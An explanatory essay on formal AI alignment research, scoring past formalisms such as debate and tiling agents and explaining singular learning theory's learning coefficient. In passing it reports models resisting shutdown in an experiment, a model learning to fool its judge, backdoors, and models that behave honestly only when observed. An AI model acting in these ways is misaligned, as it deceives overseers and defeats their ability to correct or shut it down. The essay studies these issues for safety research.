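# Judging the prospects of current formal alignment programs by the traits of past survivors

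## Formal alignment programs and the question of their prospects

AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and sets aside the question of whose wishes should count. Most alignment work is experimental. Researchers train a model, watch what it does, and change the training when they dislike the result. A smaller part is mathematical. A formal alignment program, or formal program for short, is a sustained line of research that tries to make AI safer through definitions, theorems or algorithms with stated guarantees. Formal programs active in 2026 include singular learning theory, heuristic arguments, natural latents, infra-Bayesianism and guaranteed safe AI.

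People still use some mathematical proposals for AI safety years after publication, but have dropped many others. One explanation is that the survivors tend to be connected to experiments, modest in scope, and close to how developers train AI systems. If that is right, these traits should help predict which current programs will last, though how much they help is an open question.

### How training produces a model

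A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. It takes in numbers that encode a sentence or a picture. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear rule. The last layer gives an output, such as a probability for every possible next word. The largest models have trillions of weights, and no programmer picks their values.

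Training picks the network's weights. The loss measures how badly the network does on its training data; for a language model, it is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly finding which direction to change each weight and moving all the weights a small step that way. One step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step.

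In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error rather than from fixed examples. It acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Developers often apply this method to a language model already trained to predict text, basing the reward on people's preferences between answers.

Networks can reach the same low loss by different methods. If a network is trained to add from a list of sums, one setting of its weights might store the listed answers, while another might add digit by digit and carry. Both have zero loss on the list, but only the second can add numbers that aren't on it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment has this problem on a large scale, because today's methods shape the training data but don't control the internal method the network learns. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul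 Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more worrying case, in which a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training and so can't be distinguished from an honest model on the training data.

### Testing and fixing, or guarantees in advance

The companies that build the strongest models rely on testing. Red-teamers try to provoke harmful behavior, and when they succeed, the developer retrains the model or holds it back. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, object that failing to find harmful behavior does not show that a model is free of it. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, although testers had examined it for several months. A saboteur could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret input sets off, and use cryptography to make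 it extremely hard to detect.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little overconfident, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of a clean first million. It takes three million clean miles to reduce that chance to 5%. The inference also assumes that road conditions stay the same, and more test miles don't remove that assumption. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. The problem is worse for an AI system that can tell a test from real use, since it might behave well only in the test.

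Researchers in a formal program write down the property they want and the assumptions they are willing to make, then try to prove that the property follows. The result may be a proof that a system obeys a rule on every input, an upper limit on the probability that it breaks the rule, or an asymptotic guarantee. Resolution, a nonprofit that British government researchers and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026, describes an asymptotic guarantee as one that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behavior, provided that quantities such as training time and the amount of data grow large enough. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks.

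Advocates of the formal approach cite older fields as precedents. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, which cryptographers helped found in 2026, notes that designers of early codes kept patching schemes that attackers kept breaking, until researchers defined what "secure" meant and built methods that met the definition under explicit assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. Both comparisons are encouraging, but neither is very close. Steel and inspection improved along with the theory of bridges. Cryptographers also design the systems their theorems describe, whereas alignment researchers usually have to reason about whatever gradient descent produced.

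Testing and fixing has not plainly failed so far either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it is roughly fine for today's systems because the industry has learned to observe failures and work on them. In *Import AI 461*, he expects it to stop being enough once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Testing and formal work also overlap more than their advocates' slogans suggest. Much recent work in singular learning theory consists of measurements on real networks, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a good theory of how networks generalize would make ordinary tests far more informative.

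### The five programs

Researchers use singular learning theory to study how patterns in the training data shape the structure that forms inside a network, and how that structure determines what the network does with new inputs. Timaeus leads this work, which builds on decades of mathematics by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. If it succeeds, developers could choose data and training methods with good reason to expect the intended behavior outside the training set.

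Researchers working on heuristic arguments are trying to find out whether they can predict a network's average behavior by deduction from its weights, instead of running it on samples and assuming that it behaves the same way on other inputs. ARC is the main group doing this work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, describes the hoped-for result as an estimate of how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. Developers could then train the model to reduce that estimate.

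Research on natural latents concerns concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variables are guaranteed to translate into the other's. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth says the eventual aim is to understand an AI's internal concepts well enough to pick out a good one and point the system's search for solutions at it.

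Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should learn and choose when the true environment is not among its hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* treats this situation as normal for any agent acting in the real world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel develop the theory at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy hopes that their wider theory of agents will yield formal proofs that particular alignment methods work under clear assumptions.

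Researchers working on guaranteed safe AI are trying to prove that an AI system's effects, as represented in a mathematical model of the world, stay within a written safety specification, or to put a numerical limit on the risk that they don't. Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors defined the approach, and the British research funder ARIA runs the largest project that grew out of it. If the approach succeeds, operators could put AI in charge of something like a power grid with the kind of assurance that regulators demand of aircraft.

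### Who has to judge, and why it is hard

These programs vary widely in size. Kosoy reports that CORAL spent about $400,000 in a year, and her appeal on the funding site Manifund to pay a third researcher raised nothing. A survey of the field, Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, counts between one and ten full-time researchers on heuristic arguments. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* has £59 million in funding, and Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Potential funders judged each program's prospects when deciding whether to give it money.

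Governments now judge the prospects of many alignment projects at once. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund whose backers include OpenAI and Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications; the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. It assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Reviewers may well have considered how similar mathematics had fared before, but this was not a separate criterion. Public funders also have to reassess their choices after funding begins. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of ARIA's plans, Ammann explains that the agency moved £18 million from training specialized models to mathematical tools because AI had progressed faster than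 expected.

A researcher who joins a formal alignment program stakes several years of working life on it. Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, yet he went back to run it. This can be a reasonable choice, because a one-in-ten chance of a very large benefit can be worth more than a likely small one. The decision depends on the size of the benefit as well as the chance of success, and a 10% chance makes a much stronger case for joining than a 0.1% chance.

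Good forecasts are hard to make, partly because results come slowly. Watanabe had worked on singular learning theory for about two decades when Timaeus started in October 2023, yet Timaeus still listed among its main uncertainties whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a sufficient scale. According to the ARC overview, some parts of the agenda will remain untestable for years. Resolution's founders write that no existing nonprofit in alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. That record alone is not enough to distinguish a program that will fail from one that is merely young.

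The mathematics is also specialized. The ARC overview says that the strand dealing with real-world data currently requires too much background to hand to outside academics. It also says that few people understand both ARC's methods and the alignment field well enough to make progress on another strand, the question of what to align a model to. This is awkward for a funder, because the people best able to assess the work are mostly the people doing it. It also makes traits that an outsider can check attractive, such as whether anyone has tested a prediction on a trained network.

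Finally, a theorem can be true but useless. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from some assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold in the cases that matter. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability that a coin's next flip is heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. If the coin has a fixed bias, this estimate provably converges to it. But suppose the flips come in alternating runs that double in length, such as one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After the first seven flips there have been five heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of 6/9, and the next eight flips are all tails. The rule goes wrong in the same way at the end of every run, however long the sequence lasts. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't help predict this sequence because the flips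 don't come from a coin with a fixed bias.

### From traits to a forecast

A forecast must first define success, because the programs' own goals are too ambitious and too different to compare. A workable standard is that a formalism has held up if people outside the group that proposed it still use it to build, train, test or analyze AI systems five or more years after publication. This standard falls well short of solving alignment, and a formalism could meet it while doing little for safety, for instance if developers used it only to make models more capable. But outsiders can check whether it has been met, and it applies equally to old and new formalisms.

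After fixing the standard, the forecaster scores each program from 0 to 3 on each of the three traits. These scores need checking before anyone relies on them. Whoever draws traits from past survivors already knows what survived, so the traits may fit the past much better than they predict the future. The track record of people who forecast the success of research also limits how much weight any score deserves.

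Only then is it reasonable to turn the scores into a probability. The estimate starts from the share of comparable past formalisms that held up. The score on each trait then moves it up or down according to how much more common that trait was among the successes than among the failures. A program with excellent scores can still end with a low probability if few formalisms of its kind have lasted.

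The last step is to state in advance what would change the estimate. Researchers sometimes do this for their own work. ARC needs a way to describe the structure that training puts into a network, and the ARC overview says that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that finding good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

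## How to score a program on the traits of past survivors

A formalism holds up if outsiders still use it to build, train, test or analyze AI systems after five years. Most looser standards would admit nearly every formalism.

Neither true theorems nor citations do much to distinguish one formalism from another. Researchers in this field rarely publish false theorems, and a true theorem can still have limited application. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms are safely interruptible, meaning that repeated human interruptions don't distort what the agent eventually learns. The proof is sound, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the guarantee as "algorithm-specific and asymptotic", so it doesn't cover whatever agent a company deploys. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong for the general idea that overseers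 should be able to stop an agent, but doesn't use their theorem.

A more serious rival test is whether the work changed how people think. The verdict on the power-seeking theorems reverses under that test. In a 2019 preprint, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. For example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. In three quarters of the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, the agent must stay on to reach the best state.

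This result influenced many people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists several follow-up theorems, and *Institutional AI* (2026) cites the original result as a reason to expect capable systems to seek power. But these are arguments about AI in general. "Analyze" has to mean analyzing a particular system or training method, because otherwise any argument about AI would count as use. Under that definition, the theorems have not survived.

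The influence may also have been partly bad. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, which is what people cite them for. He says that money would further many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he has other goals as well. Turner had doubts early on. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that objective maximization "seems like an unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from an advanced AI. It is hard to judge whether an idea improved people's thinking, and outsiders can't do so by looking at who uses it.

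### What became of ten formalisms

The use standard is sometimes harsh. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out requirements for a corrigible agent, one that lets its programmers correct it or turn it off. One method they studied, utility indifference, adds a compensating term to the agent's goal so it expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) credits their paper with showing how hard it is to define a utility function that meets all its requirements.

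Researchers still study the shutdown problem but have dropped utility indifference as a method for solving it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recordings of agents at work into similar tests. Neither test involves utility indifference, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) derives its corrigibility guarantee from a ranked list of utilities.

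Safe interruptibility followed the same pattern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes interruptibility a principle for AI agents. But it advises developers to build overrides that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, and these don't need Orseau and Armstrong's theorem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced tiling agents in 2013 to model an AI that rewrites itself or builds a successor. The first agent should be able to prove that the second will reason soundly. The obstacle is Löb's theorem. If a formal system proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" about some sentence, it also proves the sentence itself. A system that proved this about every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains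 that such an agent can't prove even its current reasoning sound, and describes two constructions that partly get around the problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites tiling agents but uses tools from classical computability theory.

Logical induction is better regarded but no more widely used. It concerns how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. A logical inductor sets a price for each statement, as if it were a stock, and revises the prices as proofs come in. By definition, no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks a bounded amount can make unbounded profits at these prices. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of its literature. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommends it to mathematicians as a way for an agent to reason about an unfamiliar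 program, but reports no use on a trained system.

Quantilizers are harder to score. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted policy might take and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than always taking the one that looks best. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as great, or ten times for the top 10%. *MONA* (2025), which presents a training method against reward hacking, lists quantilization as an alternative but objects that it is hard to assess what is "good enough". Many developers do something similar when they sample several answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score, but they rarely rely on the quantilizer's guarantee. A more generous scorer could count this sampling as use.

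Debate has held up. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on math problems, with a smaller Gemini model as judge. In the ordinary version, the model earned reward when the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% against 72.6%. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate helped more by keeping accuracy from falling after the peak.

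A causal influence diagram is a graph of what an agent observes, decides and values, with arrows from causes to effects. Starting in 2019, Tom Everitt and colleagues published rules for identifying an agent's incentives from such a graph. *MONA* uses one of these rules to prove what its training method does and doesn't incentivize. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draw a diagram before they act and revise it as they go. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives in a given graph but doesn't install any.

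Attainable utility preservation penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The penalty is Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|, where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and a₀ is a safe default such as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the sum but replaces each Qᵢ with a score from any available overseer, such as a smaller language model. With this penalty, weaker overseers constrained a stronger coding agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned.

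Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) is the narrowest success. It treats a human and an assistant as players in a game with a shared reward that only the human knows, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the human's actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the idea to a Minecraft-like building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but it shares authors with the original paper, so it doesn't count as outside use. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who had no part in the original, were still exploring small versions in 2024. Theorists are also still working on it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning in these games is still intractable at runtime, and it solves only a class of problems where the assistant can resolve its uncertainty in one step.

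### The scales and the scores

The scales for the three traits are new here, and nobody has validated them.

| Score | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness to real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No measurement bears on it | Of use only once a whole theory is complete | An idealized agent with no training |
| 1 | Illustrated on toy systems | A large theory with separable parts | A learner unlike gradient descent |
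| 2 | Predictions on trained networks that could have failed | A bounded question, useful when partly answered | Simplified neural networks |
| 3 | Such tests at large scale, repeated by outsiders | One quantity or procedure useful alone | Networks as practitioners train them |

Tiling agents score 0 on all three traits. No measurement was relevant to them, a partial account of self-trust doesn't justify any self-modification, and the agents prove theorems rather than learn. At the other end of the scale, attainable utility preservation scores 3 for scope, because Overman and Bayati could use its penalty without adopting the rest.

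Debate in 2026 is the example of a high score for both empirical contact and closeness. Kenton and colleagues tested it by training all the weights of a large model with reinforcement learning. They report that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that the critic learned to exploit the judge. The disagreement doesn't lower debate's score, because empirical contact measures whether researchers have run tests that an idea could fail, and an idea can score 3 and still fail them.

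Past survivors have had many years to accumulate experiments, so comparing their full records with those of current programs would be unfair. The scores below therefore count only work from roughly the first three years after publication. Under this rule, debate gets 1 for contact. Its main machine experiment in that period was a game in which two software agents argued over which digit a picture showed by revealing a few pixels to a simple classifier.

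| Formalism | Year | Fate by 2026 | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | 2013 | Not held up; cited but unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility-indifference corrigibility | 2015 | Not held up; the problem is still active | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logical induction | 2016 | Not held up; admired as theory | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilizers | 2016 | Not held up; common methods are similar | 1 | 3 | 1 |
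| Safe interruptibility | 2016 | Not held up; the term is still current | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 2016 | Held up, narrowly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Debate | 2018 | Held up | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Causal influence diagrams | 2019 | Held up | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Attainable utility preservation | 2020 | Held up | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Power-seeking theorems | 2021 | Not held up; influential | 0 | 2 | 0 |

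The four that held up have higher average scores on every trait, though ten cases are far too few to measure how much any trait matters.

One plausible reason for the pattern is that experiments expose errors early. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. They fixed this with a word limit. A theorem about ideal debaters would not have revealed the problem, because it arose from a flaw in a particular judge.

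Modest scope helps because people can use partial results. For example, an engineer can draw an influence diagram of one training method without a finished theory of agency. But modest scope is not enough by itself. Quantilizers have a simple procedure and a clean guarantee, yet few people have used them.

When a program's formal setting is close to real training, researchers don't have to translate its results before using them. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) observes that theorists tailor their frameworks to toy scenarios in order to prove guarantees, while developers widely deploy reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who wants to apply a toy-scenario theorem to a language model first has to find out which assumptions still hold, and often nobody does that work. Influence diagrams scored 0 on this trait but still survived, probably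 because almost any training setup has observations, decisions and rewards that a researcher can put in a graph.

### The case for foundations first

Many researchers in agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason, would say that this scoring rewards the wrong things. Their argument starts from Goodhart's law: a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once someone optimizes for it. *Why Agent Foundations?* gives the example of a secure device that might leak information by radio. The designers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an attacker later recovers the information from subtler statistical patterns. If the designers had required zero mutual information instead, no attacker could have learned anything from the radio signal. Both designs might have passed tests against the attackers of the time.

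Advanced AI may put the same pressure on alignment methods. A method that works on current models may depend on a proxy that fails only when a much stronger system optimizes against it, so good results today could be misleading. The necessary theory also won't always come in small, useful pieces. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's models must fit inside that world, and it must reason about itself as one more physical system. *Deconfusion* reports a common belief in the field that researchers must become less confused about such matters before they can develop robust applications.

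AI companies also have their own reasons to do the work that scores well. A model that learns to fool its judge becomes less accurate, so its developer will look for a remedy whether or not a charity pays for one. If funders followed the scores, they would pay for research that companies would do anyway and neglect theory for systems that don't exist yet, even though almost nobody else will fund it.

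Much of this argument is right about value. The scores forecast whether a program's work will be used, and a funder also has to ask what would happen without the grant. A high score for debate, for example, is a poor reason to give money to Google DeepMind. Five years may also be too short a wait for some theory, and use can be hard to see. *How theory can help AI safety* concedes that it is very difficult to trace a path from category theory papers to the code that programmers at OpenAI write.

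The objection gives much less reason to think that low-scoring theory will eventually find users. Tiling agents provide an early check, because researchers in 2026 are studying language-model agents that improve themselves, which is part of what the theory was meant for. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites tiling agents as idealized work and leaves open how such requirements would carry over to these systems. After thirteen years, the theory is still not a working tool for people who study self-improvement. That could change if AI systems begin to prove things about their successors. Levine reports that an automated pipeline now uses related mathematics to write machine-checked proofs that pairs of simple programs will cooperate.

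The radio leak example also fits the scales better than its author might expect. Mutual information earns a 3 for scope because it is a single quantity that an engineer can use by itself. *Why Agent Foundations?* proposes that the "acid test" of a good definition is to show "both empirically and mathematically" that systems which satisfy it have the expected properties. A foundations researcher who does this scores higher on empirical contact without becoming less ambitious.

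### How scoring goes wrong

Hindsight bias is the hardest error to avoid. Anyone who scores tiling agents today knows how few people used them, and may mark them down for it without noticing. Judgments made before the outcome was known are better evidence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discussed tiling agents a year after they appeared and objected that AI's recent successes had come from a shift away from logic and toward statistical learning. That amounts to a low score for closeness, given in advance. But this is only one case, and the author could have been lucky.

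Another mistake is to score a program's ambition instead of its results. Debate began with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If ideal debaters argue for enough rounds, a judge with far less computing power can settle any problem in the class. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory has to put learning at its center, though it finds it tempting to conclude that humans could supervise AI on all such problems. In practice, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver and a critic limited to 150 words or fewer. With current programs, it is easy to make the same mistake by giving credit for experiments that researchers have only planned.

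Scorers can also mistake a toy demonstration for a test. The pixel game showed how debate works but gave little evidence about whether it would work on hard questions. When researchers tried debate with human debaters and judges on reading comprehension in 2022, judges did not become significantly more accurate. According to Kenton and colleagues, later work found that debate helped when the debaters were strong humans but not when they were GPT-4. Results still depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate helps human judges, while its effects on weaker AI judges range from significant gains to losses. Early work on assistance games had a similar weakness. *AssistanceZero* notes that it used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons. Success in those worlds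 is weak evidence that an assistant could work out what a real person wants.

Finally, a list of famous cases leaves out most of the failures. All ten formalisms in the table are well known within the field. The bibliography of *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes three more from 2015 that few outsiders have heard of: model polymorphism, Vingean reflection and reflective oracles. If none of them survived, adding them would lower the survival rate from four in ten to four in thirteen. There are probably others that nobody cites.

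## Singular learning theory: what it measures in a trained network

Singular learning theory began as a way to correct ordinary statistics for models that don't fit its usual assumptions. Textbook methods assume that a model has one best setting of its parameters and that the loss rises in every direction around it. Neural networks violate both assumptions. For example, a very small network might only multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its output depends on the product ab, so a = 2 and b = 3 compute the same function as a = 1 and b = 6. The best settings form a curve, and moving along it doesn't change the loss. Real networks have many more redundancies of this kind.

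Statisticians call such models singular. For a regular model, one without these redundancies, the usual measure of complexity is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. But d/2 is the same for every solution a given network could learn, so it can't distinguish a network that has memorized a list of sums from one that has learned to add. In work that began around 2001, Watanabe found a replacement for d/2.

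### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's replacement is the learning coefficient, written λ. To define it, choose a small tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of all weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, roughly in proportion to ε^λ. (The exact law has an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), that changes much more slowly.)

The simplest cases have a single weight w. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance ten thousand times stricter shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by only a factor of 10. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing to λ.

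A loss that is quadratic in all d directions has λ = d/2, the textbook value, and flatter directions lower it. When weights interact, their contributions don't just add. The loss (a + b)² has two weights but a coefficient of only 1/2, because the loss stays the same when a rises and b falls by the same amount. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) give another example in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, w₁²w₂⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4. They also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify good weights each time the tolerance halves. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that its weights don't need much precision.

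### Trading loss against complexity

The coefficient matters to a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and revises these probabilities according to how well each setting predicts the data. The revised probabilities form the posterior. The share of the posterior close to a particular solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is that solution's free energy. For a large number of training examples n,

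F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's average loss per example and log is the natural logarithm. A lower free energy means a larger share, so the learner trades accuracy against simplicity.

Suppose there are a million examples and two solutions, with learning coefficients (λ) of 10 and 50. The logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the simpler solution's λ term is lower by 40 × 13.8, or about 553 units of free energy. Each extra 0.001 of loss adds 1,000 units. The posterior therefore favors the simpler solution unless its loss is higher by more than about 0.00055. If the losses are equal, the result depends only on λ, which is why *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as determining which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favors.

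More data favors accuracy over simplicity, because n grows much faster than log n. If the simpler solution's loss is 0.0001 higher, the learner selects that solution at a million examples but switches to the complex one at about 6.3 million. Such sudden switches are one reason researchers hoped the theory could explain why networks sometimes learn in stages.

Watanabe also linked the coefficient to performance on new data. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) states his result that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on a new example exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. In regular models, this excess is d/2n.

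### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a modern network, and its value for the whole weight space would give little information about the one solution that training found. Lau and colleagues therefore defined the local learning coefficient, which depends only on the low-loss weights near a given solution w*. They estimate it in four steps.

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss.
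2. Take many small random steps. Each step is w ← w − (h/2)[(n/log n)∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √h z, where h is the step size, z is random noise, and γ is the strength of a pull back toward w*.
3. Discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the original loss, and multiply the difference by n/log n.

The second step is ordinary gradient descent with added noise and a term that pulls the weights back toward their trained values. Researchers call it stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step needs only a small batch of the training data, which keeps the computation manageable.

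The one-weight cases show why the procedure works. When the pull is weak, the random steps raise the average loss by ½ × (log n)/n if the loss is w², and by ¼ × (log n)/n if it is w⁴. Multiplying either loss by a constant to make it steeper doesn't change the rise, because w then stays closer to the minimum. Multiplying the rise by n/log n gives the correct coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4. With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,400, so a network whose average loss rises by 0.00069 has an estimated coefficient of about 50.

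The definition uses a region with a sharp boundary around w*, while the procedure uses a gradual pull toward w*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that both give the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the proof to later work.

The person running the procedure has to make three main choices, and each can go wrong in two directions.

| Choice | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
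| Step size h | The weights have not spread out enough, so the estimate is too low | The loss spikes or the numbers overflow, and the estimate is too high |
| Pull γ | The weights wander off, sometimes to a lower loss, which makes the estimate negative | The samples reflect the pull instead of the loss |
| Chain length (number of steps) | The loss is still climbing, so the estimate is too low | Mostly wasted computing time |

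Researchers detect most of these problems by plotting the loss at each step. According to *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), a good plot rises above the starting value and then fluctuates randomly around a stable average. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate, and in their main tests they kept only the last 10% of each chain. To choose the step size, they also calculate how often an exact but slower sampler would have accepted their steps, and aim for 90% to 95%.

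### Checks against known values

An estimator like this needs testing on networks whose true learning coefficient is known. The most realistic ones are deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear function between them. Such a network can compute only what a single linear layer could, but its weights have the same redundancy as a and b above, on a far larger scale. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficients in 2024.

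Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 random deep linear networks, each with about a thousand to 100 million weights. Their estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across the whole range, even when they first had to find the solution by ordinary training. However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the perfect settings of a network, whereas Lau and colleagues measured at randomly chosen settings, where the true value could be higher.

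In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed settings whose local coefficient they could work out exactly and used them to compare five samplers. The networks had up to about 100 million weights for the most degenerate settings and about 10,000 for the others. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of plain SGLD broke down at the step sizes where its average was right. A variant called RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Its failures were also easier to notice. On a small language model, plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without warning, while the variant returned no number when it failed.

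These are good results, but no theorem explains them. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that existing proofs that SGLD converges rely on assumptions that are false for deep linear networks. Networks with nonlinear layers may also behave differently. For those, theorists mostly have bounds, such as the ones *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives for shallow networks. But Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower, more exact sampler on a small nonlinear network, and the two agreed almost perfectly. This suggests that SGLD's use of small batches does little harm, at least in small networks.

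Researchers have since applied the method to networks far larger than those on which anyone can check it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) lists applications of the coefficient and closely related measurements to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. The reward-model study, *Patterning in Practice* (2026), used the same noisy steps and the same kind of pull.

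### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Developers instead use gradient descent, which follows one path and stops at one setting. The formula doesn't guarantee that this path ends where a Bayesian learner would put most of its probability. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that theorists have proved the coefficient's influence on what a model learns only for Bayesian learning, but they suspect it also holds for gradient descent.

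This is a bigger problem for explaining training than for measuring its result. The local learning coefficient is a property of the loss around a solution, however the network got there, so an estimate can be right even if gradient descent is nothing like Bayesian updating. But the claim that training found a solution because its coefficient was low requires a link between gradient descent and Bayesian updating. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) is one attempt to supply it.

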